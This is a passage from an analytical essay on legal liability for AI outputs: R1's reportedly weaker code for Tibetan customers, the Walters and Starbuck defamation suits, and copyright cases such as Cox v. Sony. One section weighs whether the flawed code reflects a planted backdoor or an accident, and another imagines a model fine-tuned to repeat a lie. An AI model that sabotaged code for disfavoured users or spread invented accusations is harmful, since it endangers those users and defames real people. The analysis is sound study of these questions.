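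Both firms had something to gain from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security software, and its article ends with an offer of a free trial. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and technology to the US government, and its report recommends banning Chinese models from government work and praises Booz Allen's ability to test them. The measurements may still be correct, but the firms' interests are a reason to want the full outputs and to give some weight to two researchers who published their data and had nothing to sell.

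### What Chinese law requires

The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues. Article 4 forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, so writing favourably about Tibetan independence would be risky. Article 14 requires providers that find illegal content in their service to stop the output and correct the model, including by further training.

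A later national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), gives more detail. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, starting with violations of socialist values. Testers must use the model's unfiltered outputs, so a developer cannot pass by adding a filter to an uncensored model. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples and describes a test with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and at least 500 it should answer. It took effect in November 2025, too late to govern R1's training, but DeepSeek helped draft it, as did MiniMax and Alibaba's cloud company.

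Neither document calls for insecure code, and Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith and region when they choose training data and build models. If R1 writes worse programs for Uyghurs and Tibetans, DeepSeek may have violated Article 4 while trying to comply with it.

### Who answers for a side effect of required training

Suppose a Tibetan charity in India uses R1 to build its donation page, and a thief steals donors' card numbers through a flaw in the code. DeepSeek could say that Chinese law required it to train the model politically. That would be a fair answer to a complaint about a refusal, but a poor one to a complaint about the theft, because the law restricted what DeepSeek's service could publish and left the company to choose the training data, method and tests. The Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China,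 so they did not require DeepSeek to release the same weights to foreigners, although maintaining two versions would have cost more.

American law makes a similar distinction for military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers it knew about. The rule protects US government contractors, so DeepSeek could not use it, but its logic seems right for required training. A contractor should be able to shift blame to a state that specified the dangerous feature, but "uphold the Core Socialist Values" does not specify how a website should store card numbers.

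The Chinese state wanted political obedience, but no one has shown that it wanted insecure donation pages. It still deserves some blame if it requires developers to change their models in a way that makes them dangerous, and more if it keeps the rule after learning of the danger. But a claim by the charity against the state would probably be worthless, because foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts.

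When DeepSeek released R1, hardly anyone could have predicted that political training might weaken the code a model writes. CrowdStrike's report made that risk foreseeable in November 2025, even if its numbers were exaggerated, because it showed developers exactly what to test. It is easy to ask a model for the same program on behalf of a Tibetan charity and a football club, and a developer that has released new coding models since then without running this test looks negligent. A company that builds products on these models should run the same test, and should have someone review any code that handles card numbers, whoever the customer is.

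### Telling design from accident

A planted backdoor usually has a wide gap between r and r_c, the rates with and without the trigger. For R1 and the Tibetan control system, r was 27.2% and r_c was 19% or 22.8%, depending on the baseline. Betley's team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and got its rate above 80%. A careful saboteur might settle for a faint effect to avoid detection, but a spy trying to break into a Tibetan power station would gain almost nothing from such a small rise in the chance of a flaw.

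The flaws themselves also look more like carelessness than sabotage. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, code for a Tibetan financial institution had hard-coded passwords or other secret values and was not valid PHP, the language R1 was supposed to use. A saboteur would want the program to run so that someone would install it. Flaws that always took the same unusual form, which only an insider would know how to exploit, would suggest sabotage.

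Experiments on the weights can narrow the possibilities. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo, a company that sells a service for removing unwanted behaviour from models, tested a small version of Qwen3-Coder. Hirundo had the model build the same app 190 times for each of several named customers, then attacked the apps. Those built for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those built for a Chinese one. The gap disappeared after Hirundo removed the model's political alignment from its weights.

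Hirundo ran the model itself, so an online service's filters cannot explain the gap. Booz Allen's representative told Fox News that its team had used the Chinese models online, so filters could explain its results. Hirundo's result also links the weaker code to the political training, as the accident theory predicts. But the result would be the same if Alibaba had deliberately trained the model to write worse code for Americans and the procedure had erased that training too. Hirundo also tested only one app and one small model, and it sells the procedure it tested.

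A better experiment would go the other way: fine-tune a model that has had no such political training only on refusals and party-line answers, with no code in the data, and test whether it then writes worse programs for Tibetans. If it does, an accident would be enough to explain DeepSeek's flawed code. If it doesn't, there would be more reason to suspect DeepSeek of intent, though the researchers might also have failed to copy its training closely enough.

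As in the painkiller example, the strongest evidence would be in the developer's files, such as training examples that paired Tibetan customers with flawed code, or tests in which staff measured the gap and tried to widen it. The 2025 standard recommends that providers store their safety examples separately, which would make the political training data easier to find. Article 19 of the Measures lets Chinese regulators demand an explanation of a provider's training data and labelling rules, but also requires them to keep commercial secrets. The regulators best placed to find the evidence therefore work for the state that required the training, and the charity's lawyer would have little hope of getting it from them.

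American politicians have not waited for such evidence. Congressman Darin LaHood told Politico that CrowdStrike's research showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal" against the United States, a claim Uren considers not entirely justified on technical grounds. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the US government banned DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies in October 2026. A month later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. A government can reasonably refuse to buy a model because it might write unsafe code, whatever the cause, but to hold DeepSeek liable for sabotage, it would have to prove that somebody meant the code to be unsafe.

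## False statements about people: Walters v. OpenAI

In American defamation law, what somebody at a company knew can decide the case. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation and reaches someone other than that person. If a chatbot falsely calls a man a thief, he can prove all of that and still lose if nobody at the company that trained it had the required state of mind. Mark Walters, an American radio host, lost his suit against OpenAI partly for that reason.

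### The invented embezzlement

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Walters, one of the foundation's spokesmen, of embezzling its money. Radio Ink's *Georgia Judge Dismisses Salem Host's AI Defamation Case* (2025) reports that the real lawsuit did not mention him. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious at once and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

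Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025. Law professor Eric Goldman quotes her order at length (Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). She gave three reasons, and each was enough to defeat the claim:

- A reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output for "actual facts". He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, it had warned him repeatedly about errors, and its data ended before anyone filed the lawsuit.
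- Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or under the stricter test for public figures.
- Walters admitted that he had lost nothing. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never made the necessary request for a retraction.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance. Walters would have lost on the first or third ground even if OpenAI had been badly at fault, and a Georgia trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Cason's reasoning about fault is still useful because later plaintiffs will face the same arguments.

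### Negligence and actual malice

A private person who sues for defamation must generally prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher should have known the statement was false. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", a standard the US Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect public debate. It means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later explained that recklessness requires the publisher to have actually had serious doubts about the statement's truth. Despite the name, spite is neither required nor sufficient, so an engineer who hated Walters but believed the embezzlement story would not have actual malice.

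OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argues that Walters is a nationally known public figure. Cason agreed, noting that his programme attracts 1.2 million people for each 15-minute segment. She also found that he had not proved even negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test for negligence is what a reasonable publisher with the usual skill of the profession would have done. Walters offered no evidence of this. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters called no one to contradict him.

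Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard and so will nearly always meet that standard. A better-prepared plaintiff could reply that common practice does not settle what is reasonable. Learned Hand, whose negligence formula appears above, wrote in 1932 that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A plaintiff's expert might argue that a chatbot should look for a source before it accuses a named person of a crime. Many chatbots already search the web, so the burden of this precaution would be small.

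### Knowing that a model errs

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew that ChatGPT made things up, and he cited the company's own disclaimers as proof. His lawyer told the court that "a prudent man" would not release a system that invents falsehoods about people, according to the ABA Journal. Cason answered that such a rule would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT without paying for every mistake, however careful the company was.

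She also counted the disclaimers in OpenAI's favour. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations* quotes her as writing that the warnings "negate any possibility" that a jury could find actual malice. That goes too far as a general rule, because a newspaper that knowingly printed a lie could not escape liability by adding that it sometimes makes mistakes. Walters would still have lost without this argument, since he had no evidence that anybody at OpenAI knew about the sentence before Riehl read it.

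In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) predicted this difficulty. They distinguish general knowledge that a chatbot might defame people from specific knowledge that it makes a particular false claim about a particular person. Courts applying the actual malice standard have usually required specific knowledge. Similarly, in copyright law, a US appeals court held that general awareness of pirated videos on YouTube was not enough to make the company liable. Henderson and colleagues conclude that a company may be liable if it knows its model regularly produces a particular falsehood and does nothing. In an example involving Lemley himself, ChatGPT 3.5 said he had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has written about trade secrets. Nobody trained it to say so, and OpenAI had no reason to know about the claim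 until someone complained.

The line between the two kinds of knowledge is blurry. Suppose a developer's tests show that 2% of its chatbot's statements about living people are false. That result gives the developer no serious doubts about any one statement. But suppose the tests also show that when users ask what crimes an obscure person has committed, 60% of the chatbot's accusations are invented. The developer then has good reason to doubt every accusation of that type, even those against people the developer has never heard of. A plaintiff could fairly call it reckless to let the chatbot keep answering such questions.

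Two lawsuits against Google may show how specific a warning has to be. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, first complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot was making false claims about him. In summer 2025 he sent two letters to Google's legal department. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware ruling on whether the case could go ahead, lists 22 statements that Starbuck says Google's AI made after that. They include accusations of rape, a shooting and a false claim of military service.

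The judge had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods, if any, they identified. Their contents could matter a great deal, because a letter about an invented rape does not put Google on notice that a later story about a shooting is false. A letter about the claim that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 could be more relevant, because that claim appears four times in the list. Starbuck could also argue that after enough invented crimes, Google had reason to doubt its models' later output about him.

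Starbuck's most unusual evidence comes from the AI itself. He alleges that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls this a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. Google replied that Starbuck can hardly rely on a system that, by his own account, keeps inventing things about him. Google is right. Sheshadri and colleagues' altered models, described earlier, often confessed to faults they did not have. Starbuck needs the emails in which executives ordered such a bias, if they exist, and a chatbot would not ordinarily have seen them.

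He may now get the chance to look for them, because on 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss any part of his claim. At this stage, Delaware courts assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the claim could possibly succeed, so the ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

James Keene's case against Google, in a federal court in Illinois, may be a cleaner test. Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. In September 2026 the judge let part of his claim proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his amended complaint, filed that October. Keene alleges that Google told users in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence. He says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated this in June 2026, long after he had told the company it was wrong. Publishers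 do not have to believe everyone who denies an accusation, but Google could have checked quite easily whether Keene was in prison.

Other claims may never produce a ruling on fault. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, a Maryland man named Battle sued Microsoft after its search engine confused him with a convicted criminal, and the court sent the dispute to private arbitration.

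### The same sentence, planted by fine-tuning

Suppose Riehl had read the same sentence about Walters, but ChatGPT had produced it because an OpenAI employee had fine-tuned it on several hundred dialogues about the embezzlement.

Walters might still lose, because Riehl would have been just as sceptical and what he read would still not have harmed Walters. But a model with this training would probably repeat the accusation to almost anyone who asked about Walters, including listeners and advertisers with no reason to doubt it. Walters would then find it much easier to show that a reader believed the story and that he lost a contract because of it.

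If an OpenAI employee had written the accusation into the training data, it would also be easier to show that the statement was OpenAI's, because the company could not argue that nobody there decided to make it. The company can argue this about an accidental falsehood, but Henderson and colleagues expect courts to reject the argument in most cases, because the company chose to build a system that answers questions. They make an exception when a user asks for a story about a robbery by a named man, since the user then knows it is fiction.

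The biggest change concerns fault. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court looked for actual malice in the people at the newspaper responsible for the publication. Nobody is responsible in that sense for an accidental sentence, because no one approved it or saw it before the user did. With fine-tuning, someone is responsible, and Walters's lawyer can question him under oath and read his messages. If he made up the embezzlement, he knew it was false, and Walters has proved actual malice. That would also remove one obstacle to presumed and punitive damages.

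However, the dialogues prove only that the employee wanted ChatGPT to make the accusation. He may have copied it from a blog and believed it. He might then be negligent for not checking, but he would not have acted with actual malice, so Walters, as a public figure, would lose again. Specific training therefore solves the problem of general knowledge, but a public figure must still prove that the trainer knew or suspected that the claim was false. For a private person, who needs to prove only negligence, the dialogues might be nearly enough, since reading the real lawsuit for a few minutes would have shown that the story was wrong.

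As in the insecure-code experiments, narrow training on another subject, such as true-crime stories, would not show that anyone had targeted Walters. If someone had planted the sentence by modifying the model, most of the responsibility would shift to whoever modified it. Henderson and colleagues suggest that holding a third party liable makes more sense the more it has changed the system, though the original developer might still be negligent for failing to take precautions.

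### Section 230

Even a plaintiff who can prove fault may face a defence under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a lie about Walters on Facebook, Walters can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The immunity depends on who created the content, so a service usually remains immune even after someone tells it that a post is false.

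Whether a chatbot's output counts as someone else's content depends on how the company built it. Henderson and colleagues describe a range of designs. A system that only quotes other websites is close to a search engine, and courts have given search engines immunity for the snippets under their links. But one system, asked what to do during a seizure, quoted the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. A court might well refuse immunity in that case, because the website was accurate and the harm came from how the system used it.

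A company has a weaker claim to immunity if its system finds web pages and summarises them in its own words, because the summary can contain accusations that appear on none of the pages. The claim is weaker still if the model writes from its weights. A company that hires people to write training examples starts to look like any business that publishes its own material. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) says that the more a company shapes a model's speech to its own preferences, the less likely it is to keep its immunity. Ratings from ordinary users might count as other people's content, but several hundred dialogues written by an employee would not, and the planted sentence about Walters would be OpenAI's own speech.

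Some commentators' argument that Section 230 should protect chatbots in general, because their training data come from other people, seems to be losing. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that the law does not cover text an AI generates, and two of the law's drafters agree. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 offers no protection in Starbuck's case. Google's three arguments for dismissing that case concerned damages, publication and actual malice, not Section 230.

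### Whether the law discourages repair

Developers also fine-tune models to stop them from saying certain things. Suppose that Walters complains, and OpenAI writes a hundred dialogues that correctly say nobody has accused him of embezzlement and fine-tunes ChatGPT on them. This mostly works, but a month later ChatGPT tells another user that he was accused. Walters's lawyer can now use the dialogues to prove that OpenAI knew this particular claim was false. A competitor that ignores its complaints would not have created this evidence against itself.

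Henderson and colleagues raise this as an objection to existing law. A developer that writes its own corrections reduces the harm but may lose its immunity and create evidence of its state of mind. The objection applies fully to any rule that increases responsibility with specificity, because a correction is as specific as a planted lie. Congress passed Section 230 partly to solve an older form of the problem. In 1995 a New York court had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, which gave its competitors a reason not to moderate theirs.

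Henderson and colleagues offer two reasons why developers might repair their models anyway. One is that repair counts as reasonable care, which defeats a claim of negligence. *Walters* supports this, since Cason gave OpenAI credit for training ChatGPT to make fewer errors. According to a commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, her ruling also encourages companies to be open about their products' problems. But reasonable care only defeats a claim of negligence, and a public figure who can prove that a company knew a statement was false does not need to prove negligence. Goldman reads Cason's ruling as implying that efforts to reduce false output rule out actual malice. His reading would remove the objection, but it would also protect a company that did excellent work on accuracy in general and deliberately planted one lie about a politician.

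The other reason is wilful blindness, the rule that a person who deliberately avoids learning something may count as knowing it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that sends all complaints to a mailbox nobody opens has taken such a step, and it surely believes that its chatbot is defaming somebody. But it has no particular belief about Walters, so the doctrine applies only if courts accept general knowledge as enough, and Henderson and colleagues admit that they may not.

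The argument from wilful blindness is stronger once somebody has read the complaint. Henderson and colleagues cite a California case in which a politician kept saying her opponent had been dishonourably discharged from the military after he had shown her an official document to the contrary. An appeals court thought her failure to check could be evidence of actual malice. A developer that reads Walters's letter, with the real lawsuit attached, and refuses to look into it is in much the same position.

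The objection is also less serious if Walters has written to OpenAI, because his letter already proves that the company had notice and the corrective dialogues add little. The dialogues matter more if the company discovered the falsehood in its own tests. The danger then is that companies may stop testing, as Henderson and colleagues also foresee. The US federal rules of evidence only partly address this. They bar a plaintiff from using a repair to prove that the defendant was at fault for an earlier injury. That would protect OpenAI if Walters sued over the first answer, but not if he sued over an answer that ChatGPT gave after the repair.

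Courts could deal with most of what remains by separating knowledge that a statement is false from the expectation that the model will repeat it. Someone who plants a lie and someone who trains the model to correct it both know that it is false, but the second expects the model to stop repeating it. If the developer tests the model after the correction, finds that it still makes the accusation in a third of its answers and leaves it running, the developer deserves to lose. If the accusation appears in only one answer out of ten thousand, the developer has done what anyone could reasonably ask, even though it knew the accusation was false.

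Henderson and colleagues would go further and drop state of mind from defamation cases about AI. Developers would be liable if they had not followed standard practices for reducing false statements, and would have a safe harbour if they had. The proposal would also consider a duty to act on complaints, with safeguards against people who want to suppress the truth. It would remove the penalty for repair, but legislators cannot simply replace actual malice for public figures, because the Supreme Court derived that standard from the Constitution. Legislators could still create the safe harbour, since it would only reduce liability. It should exclude falsehoods that a developer plants deliberately, because otherwise a company that followed every standard practice would be protected even when it used its model to lie about its critics.

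### Hamburg and Munich

German courts have ruled against AI companies without examining what anyone knew. On 6 August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning group that says it receives none. On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI to stop making the claim and set a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

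Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to support it with evidence, and it submitted none. The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because xAI ran the account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there. They also thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight, because Grok describes them as based on facts. In the Georgia case, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings to users had helped its defense. The order is about a page long and does not address whether the claim came from Grok's training, its instructions or a web page it had found.

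Campact's win and Walters's loss are not directly comparable, because Walters sued for damages, while Campact asked the court to stop a statement that was still online. German law requires fault for damages but not for such an order. Fault would also matter if Grok repeated the claim, since German courts impose fines for violating an order only when the breach is culpable. xAI could delete the post immediately, but it might need a filter or corrective fine-tuning to keep Grok from making the claim again. An American plaintiff could use that fine-tuning as evidence of knowledge, whereas in Hamburg it would help show that xAI had tried to obey the order.

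LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, applied a similar approach to Google's AI Overviews on 28 May. The overviews had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to fraud and subscription traps, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it should be liable only after someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The publishers' lawyers had complained by email on 2 February, but Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form. On 10 February, an overview still made much the same claims.

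In an American court, the lawyers would have argued about whether that exchange gave Google knowledge. The Munich court instead attributed the overviews to Google and prohibited most of the statements, even though Google said that its system had since revised the text and the old version no longer appeared. The revision did not count as an admission. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported in June that the company would appeal.

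## Copyright: Cox v. Sony and GEMA v. OpenAI

The Munich court that ruled against Google had ruled against OpenAI six months earlier, in a copyright case. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs, and the court held OpenAI responsible even though the model had learned them through broad training. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court seemed to take the opposite approach in *Cox v. Sony*, deciding that an internet provider was not responsible for its customers' music piracy even though it knew about much of it. AI companies soon began citing the decision in their defence.

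The two cases involve different kinds of claim. A direct infringer copies a protected work without permission, while a contributory infringer helps or encourages someone else to do it. Someone who uses an image generator to make pictures of Spider-Man and sells them on T-shirts is probably a direct infringer. Disney, which owns Marvel, could sue the generator's developer for contributing to that infringement, or argue that the developer made the copies itself.

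### From the Betamax to Cox

The US Copyright Act does not specify when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges have worked out the rules case by case. In an important early case, Universal and Disney sued Sony because customers used its Betamax home video recorder to copy television programmes. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that a company may sell a copying machine that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a programme to watch later was such a use. Law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), recounts that some copyright owners did not object to this, including the children's presenter Mister Rogers. The Court held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use even without the owner's permission. Fair use is the American exception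 that allows some unauthorised copying.

*Grokster* (2005) was about file-sharing software that people used mainly to swap pirated music and films. The software could also share lawful files, so its makers relied on the Betamax ruling. They lost because there was separate evidence that they wanted people to infringe. They had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. They had not tried to filter out pirated files, and they earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The Court said the lack of filters would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

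Meanwhile, lower courts followed a broader rule from a 1971 appeals decision, under which anyone who knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it was liable. Record companies sued Cox under this rule. They had sent it more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about subscribers who were sharing pirated music. Cox gave subscribers up to 13 strikes and cut off only 32 for repeated infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion, or just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

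All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is "tailored to that infringement". Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough. Cox had not promoted piracy, and Thomas counted its warnings, though weak, as evidence that it had discouraged piracy.

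On the scale of fault described earlier, the majority requires something close to purpose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, would also have accepted near-certain knowledge. In a separate opinion, she agreed that Cox should win but complained that the majority had limited liability to two theories "without any meaningful explanation". She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, which lets a court infer intent from what a defendant knew. In her view, Cox did not know enough because each notice identified only an internet connection, which anyone in the house or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password might have used for piracy.

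A company that runs an image generator usually knows much more than Cox did, because it receives every prompt and produces every picture. If a logged-in customer orders a new Spider-Man T-shirt design each morning, the company can find out what he is doing. Sotomayor's approach might make the company liable if it found out and kept serving him. Thomas's approach would make it liable as a contributor only if it had encouraged the infringement or its service had little other use. Ochoa criticises the majority on similar grounds, since Sony lost contact with a video recorder after selling it, whereas a service provider can stop serving a customer at any time.

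### What "tailored" means

Thomas counted a service as "tailored" only if it could not be put to any "substantial" or "commercially significant" use that does not infringe. His definition depends on what people can do with the service, whereas in ordinary English a tailored service is one designed for a particular purpose. The ordinary meaning would describe narrow training well. Thomas took his definition from Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Grokster*, but Ochoa points out that her opinion never uses the word "tailored".

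Thomas also wrote that Cox "did not tailor its service to make copyright infringement easier" (quoted in Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). That sounds more like a test of design. He modelled the two theories on patent law, which combines both ideas. Someone who sells a component is liable only if they know it is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement and it has no other substantial use.

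Courts did not need to choose between these readings for internet access, because Cox had not designed it for piracy and it has many lawful uses. They may have to choose for a fine-tuned model, because a developer can target a copyrighted character in training and the model can still have lawful uses. A design test would bring copyright closer to criminal offences that depend on what someone made a tool for, but Thomas's stated definition uses the capability test.

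### A general image generator

Suppose a developer trains an image generator on a large, varied collection of pictures. The generator can draw Spider-Man because the collection included him, and the developer knows that some users ask for him but does nothing to encourage it. Most of the generator's output does not infringe copyright. Under *Cox*, the developer is not a contributory infringer, and on Thomas's reasoning it would not become one even if Disney complained repeatedly.

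OpenAI made a similar argument about ChatGPT. The *New York Times* had accused OpenAI of contributing to infringement by ChatGPT's users. It dropped that claim after OpenAI argued that the newspaper could not prove the intent *Cox* requires, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. In August 2026 Judge Sidney Stein permanently dismissed the news publishers' "material contribution" claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. He also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new theories against Microsoft, according to the same blog's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

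Because the publishers had dropped the original claims, Stein did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. Still, they had spent years on this lawsuit and were unlikely to abandon a claim they thought they could win. Another publisher, Ziff Davis, kept the option to refile its claims about newer models, including GPT-5.

Judges may not all follow Thomas so closely. A photographer sued Twitter, now X, alleging that it did nothing after he sent it more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court let his claims proceed and distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) concludes that the decision does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringements. That is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, in which he repeats that failing to prevent infringement does not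 make a provider liable. But a developer that ignored letters like Disney's would still be taking a legal risk.

### A fine-tune trained on one character

Someone could fine-tune the same generator on several hundred stills of Spider-Man and publish the result for download. This training data is as specific as the dialogues about the painkiller. If "tailored" refers to design, the fine-tuned model is clearly tailored to drawing a protected character.

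If it refers to possible uses, the trainer has two arguments. Fans could use the fine-tune to make parodies, some of which would be fair use, and the Betamax court counted fair uses that the copyright owner had not authorised. A court might reply that parody would be too small a share of the model's use. The trainer could also say that his model still draws landscapes and cats, because he built it on a general one. But people can already get those from the general model, and his fine-tuning only made its pictures of Spider-Man more accurate.

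A ruling against NVIDIA, the chipmaker, suggests a court would look at what the trainer added. NVIDIA offers customers a toolkit for building language models. Several authors say the toolkit included scripts for downloading The Pile, a dataset that contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA (2026) argued in its brief that the toolkit is a general-purpose platform with substantial lawful uses and therefore cannot be tailored to infringement.

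In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory infringement claim. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he considered the scripts, whose only purpose, the authors alleged, was to speed up infringement, separately from the rest of the toolkit. He also held that the authors had plausibly alleged inducement. NVIDIA had not advertised piracy, but writing and distributing the code could be another way to encourage it.

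At this stage Tigar had to assume that the authors' allegations were true. NVIDIA may do better once the court considers evidence, because The Pile contains much besides books, including Wikipedia articles, so a script that downloads it seems to have some lawful use. The case is also about customers copying a dataset, not a model's output. Even so, if Tigar was right to examine the scripts separately, a court could examine a Spider-Man fine-tune separately from the model underneath it.

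Even very narrow training does not establish infringement by itself. Someone could fine-tune a generator just as narrowly on Mickey Mouse as he appears in *Steamboat Willie*, a 1928 cartoon whose American copyright has expired. The training method, the number of pictures and the clarity of the trainer's aim might all be the same, but nobody would have a claim over a faithful copy of that early Mickey.

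### A general generator sold as a copying machine

The developer of the general generator could also advertise it with pictures of Spider-Man. The developer would then risk liability for inducement, even though the training and the weights had not changed. All the evidence would be in the advertisements, so an expert could not find it by examining the model.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. say that MiniMax did this. MiniMax, one of the Chinese developers whose coding models Booz Allen tested, also runs a generator called Hailuo AI, marketed as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes advertisements full of the studios' superheroes on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram, and paid partnerships with Instagram users who posted more of these characters. The company continued after the studios wrote to ask it to stop.

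In May 2026 a federal judge in California, Stanley Blumenfeld, refused to dismiss the case. He held that the targeted advertising was enough for a plausible claim of inducement. Under *Cox*, ignoring the letter would probably not have been enough on its own.

Midjourney, which runs another image generator, is fighting Disney and Warner Bros. over the same point. Both sides accept that inducing infringement is enough for liability, but they dispute whether Midjourney did so. The studios argue that *Cox* leaves room for claims about intentionally promoting infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney replied in an August 2026 brief that their allegations do not amount to the clear and affirmative encouragement that the Supreme Court requires (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*,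 2026).

Because *Cox* requires more than knowledge for contributory liability, it is also more favorable than defamation law to developers who correct their models. A developer that trains its generator to refuse requests for Spider-Man shows that it knew users were asking for him. That knowledge alone does not make it liable for contributory copyright infringement, and the refusals are evidence that it did not want people to infringe. In a defamation case, corrective training might instead help the plaintiff prove actual malice.

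### Infringement without intent

*Cox* does not protect a developer that infringes directly. Direct infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent, as Ochoa notes, so a company can be liable for a copy that nobody there wanted or noticed. The decision also leaves vicarious liability formally untouched, which applies to a defendant who has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, such as the owner of a venue where bands play songs without permission. Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA, with permission to try again, because the plaintiffs had not shown that it could control what its customers did with the scripts or that access to The Pile drew customers. A company that runs a generator on its own servers would find it harder to deny having control.

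The difficulty with direct infringement is deciding who made the copy. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that when a cable customer recorded a programme on a machine at the cable company's premises, the customer, not the company, made the copy. An AI developer can argue that a user who types a prompt likewise makes any copy that the model outputs.

The comparison is not very convincing. The cable customer chose a particular programme, and the machine copied what was being broadcast. When someone types "Spider-Man on a rooftop", the generator adds the costume, the pose and the rest of the picture. The studios similarly alleged that MiniMax's pictures often contained costumes, accessories and background details that the prompts had not mentioned. Blumenfeld also let their direct claims proceed, over both the training and the output. MiniMax can still contest the facts and raise other defences.

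State of mind still affects how much a direct infringer has to pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a successful plaintiff can choose damages set by statute, normally between $750 and $30,000 for each work, with a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a generator that had infringed 1,000 works, the range would be:

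- Ordinary infringement: $750,000 to $30 million
- Wilful infringement: up to $150 million

A developer that deliberately trained on one studio's characters could therefore pay much more per work than a developer whose generator reproduced them by accident, even if both were liable.

### Song lyrics in a broadly trained model

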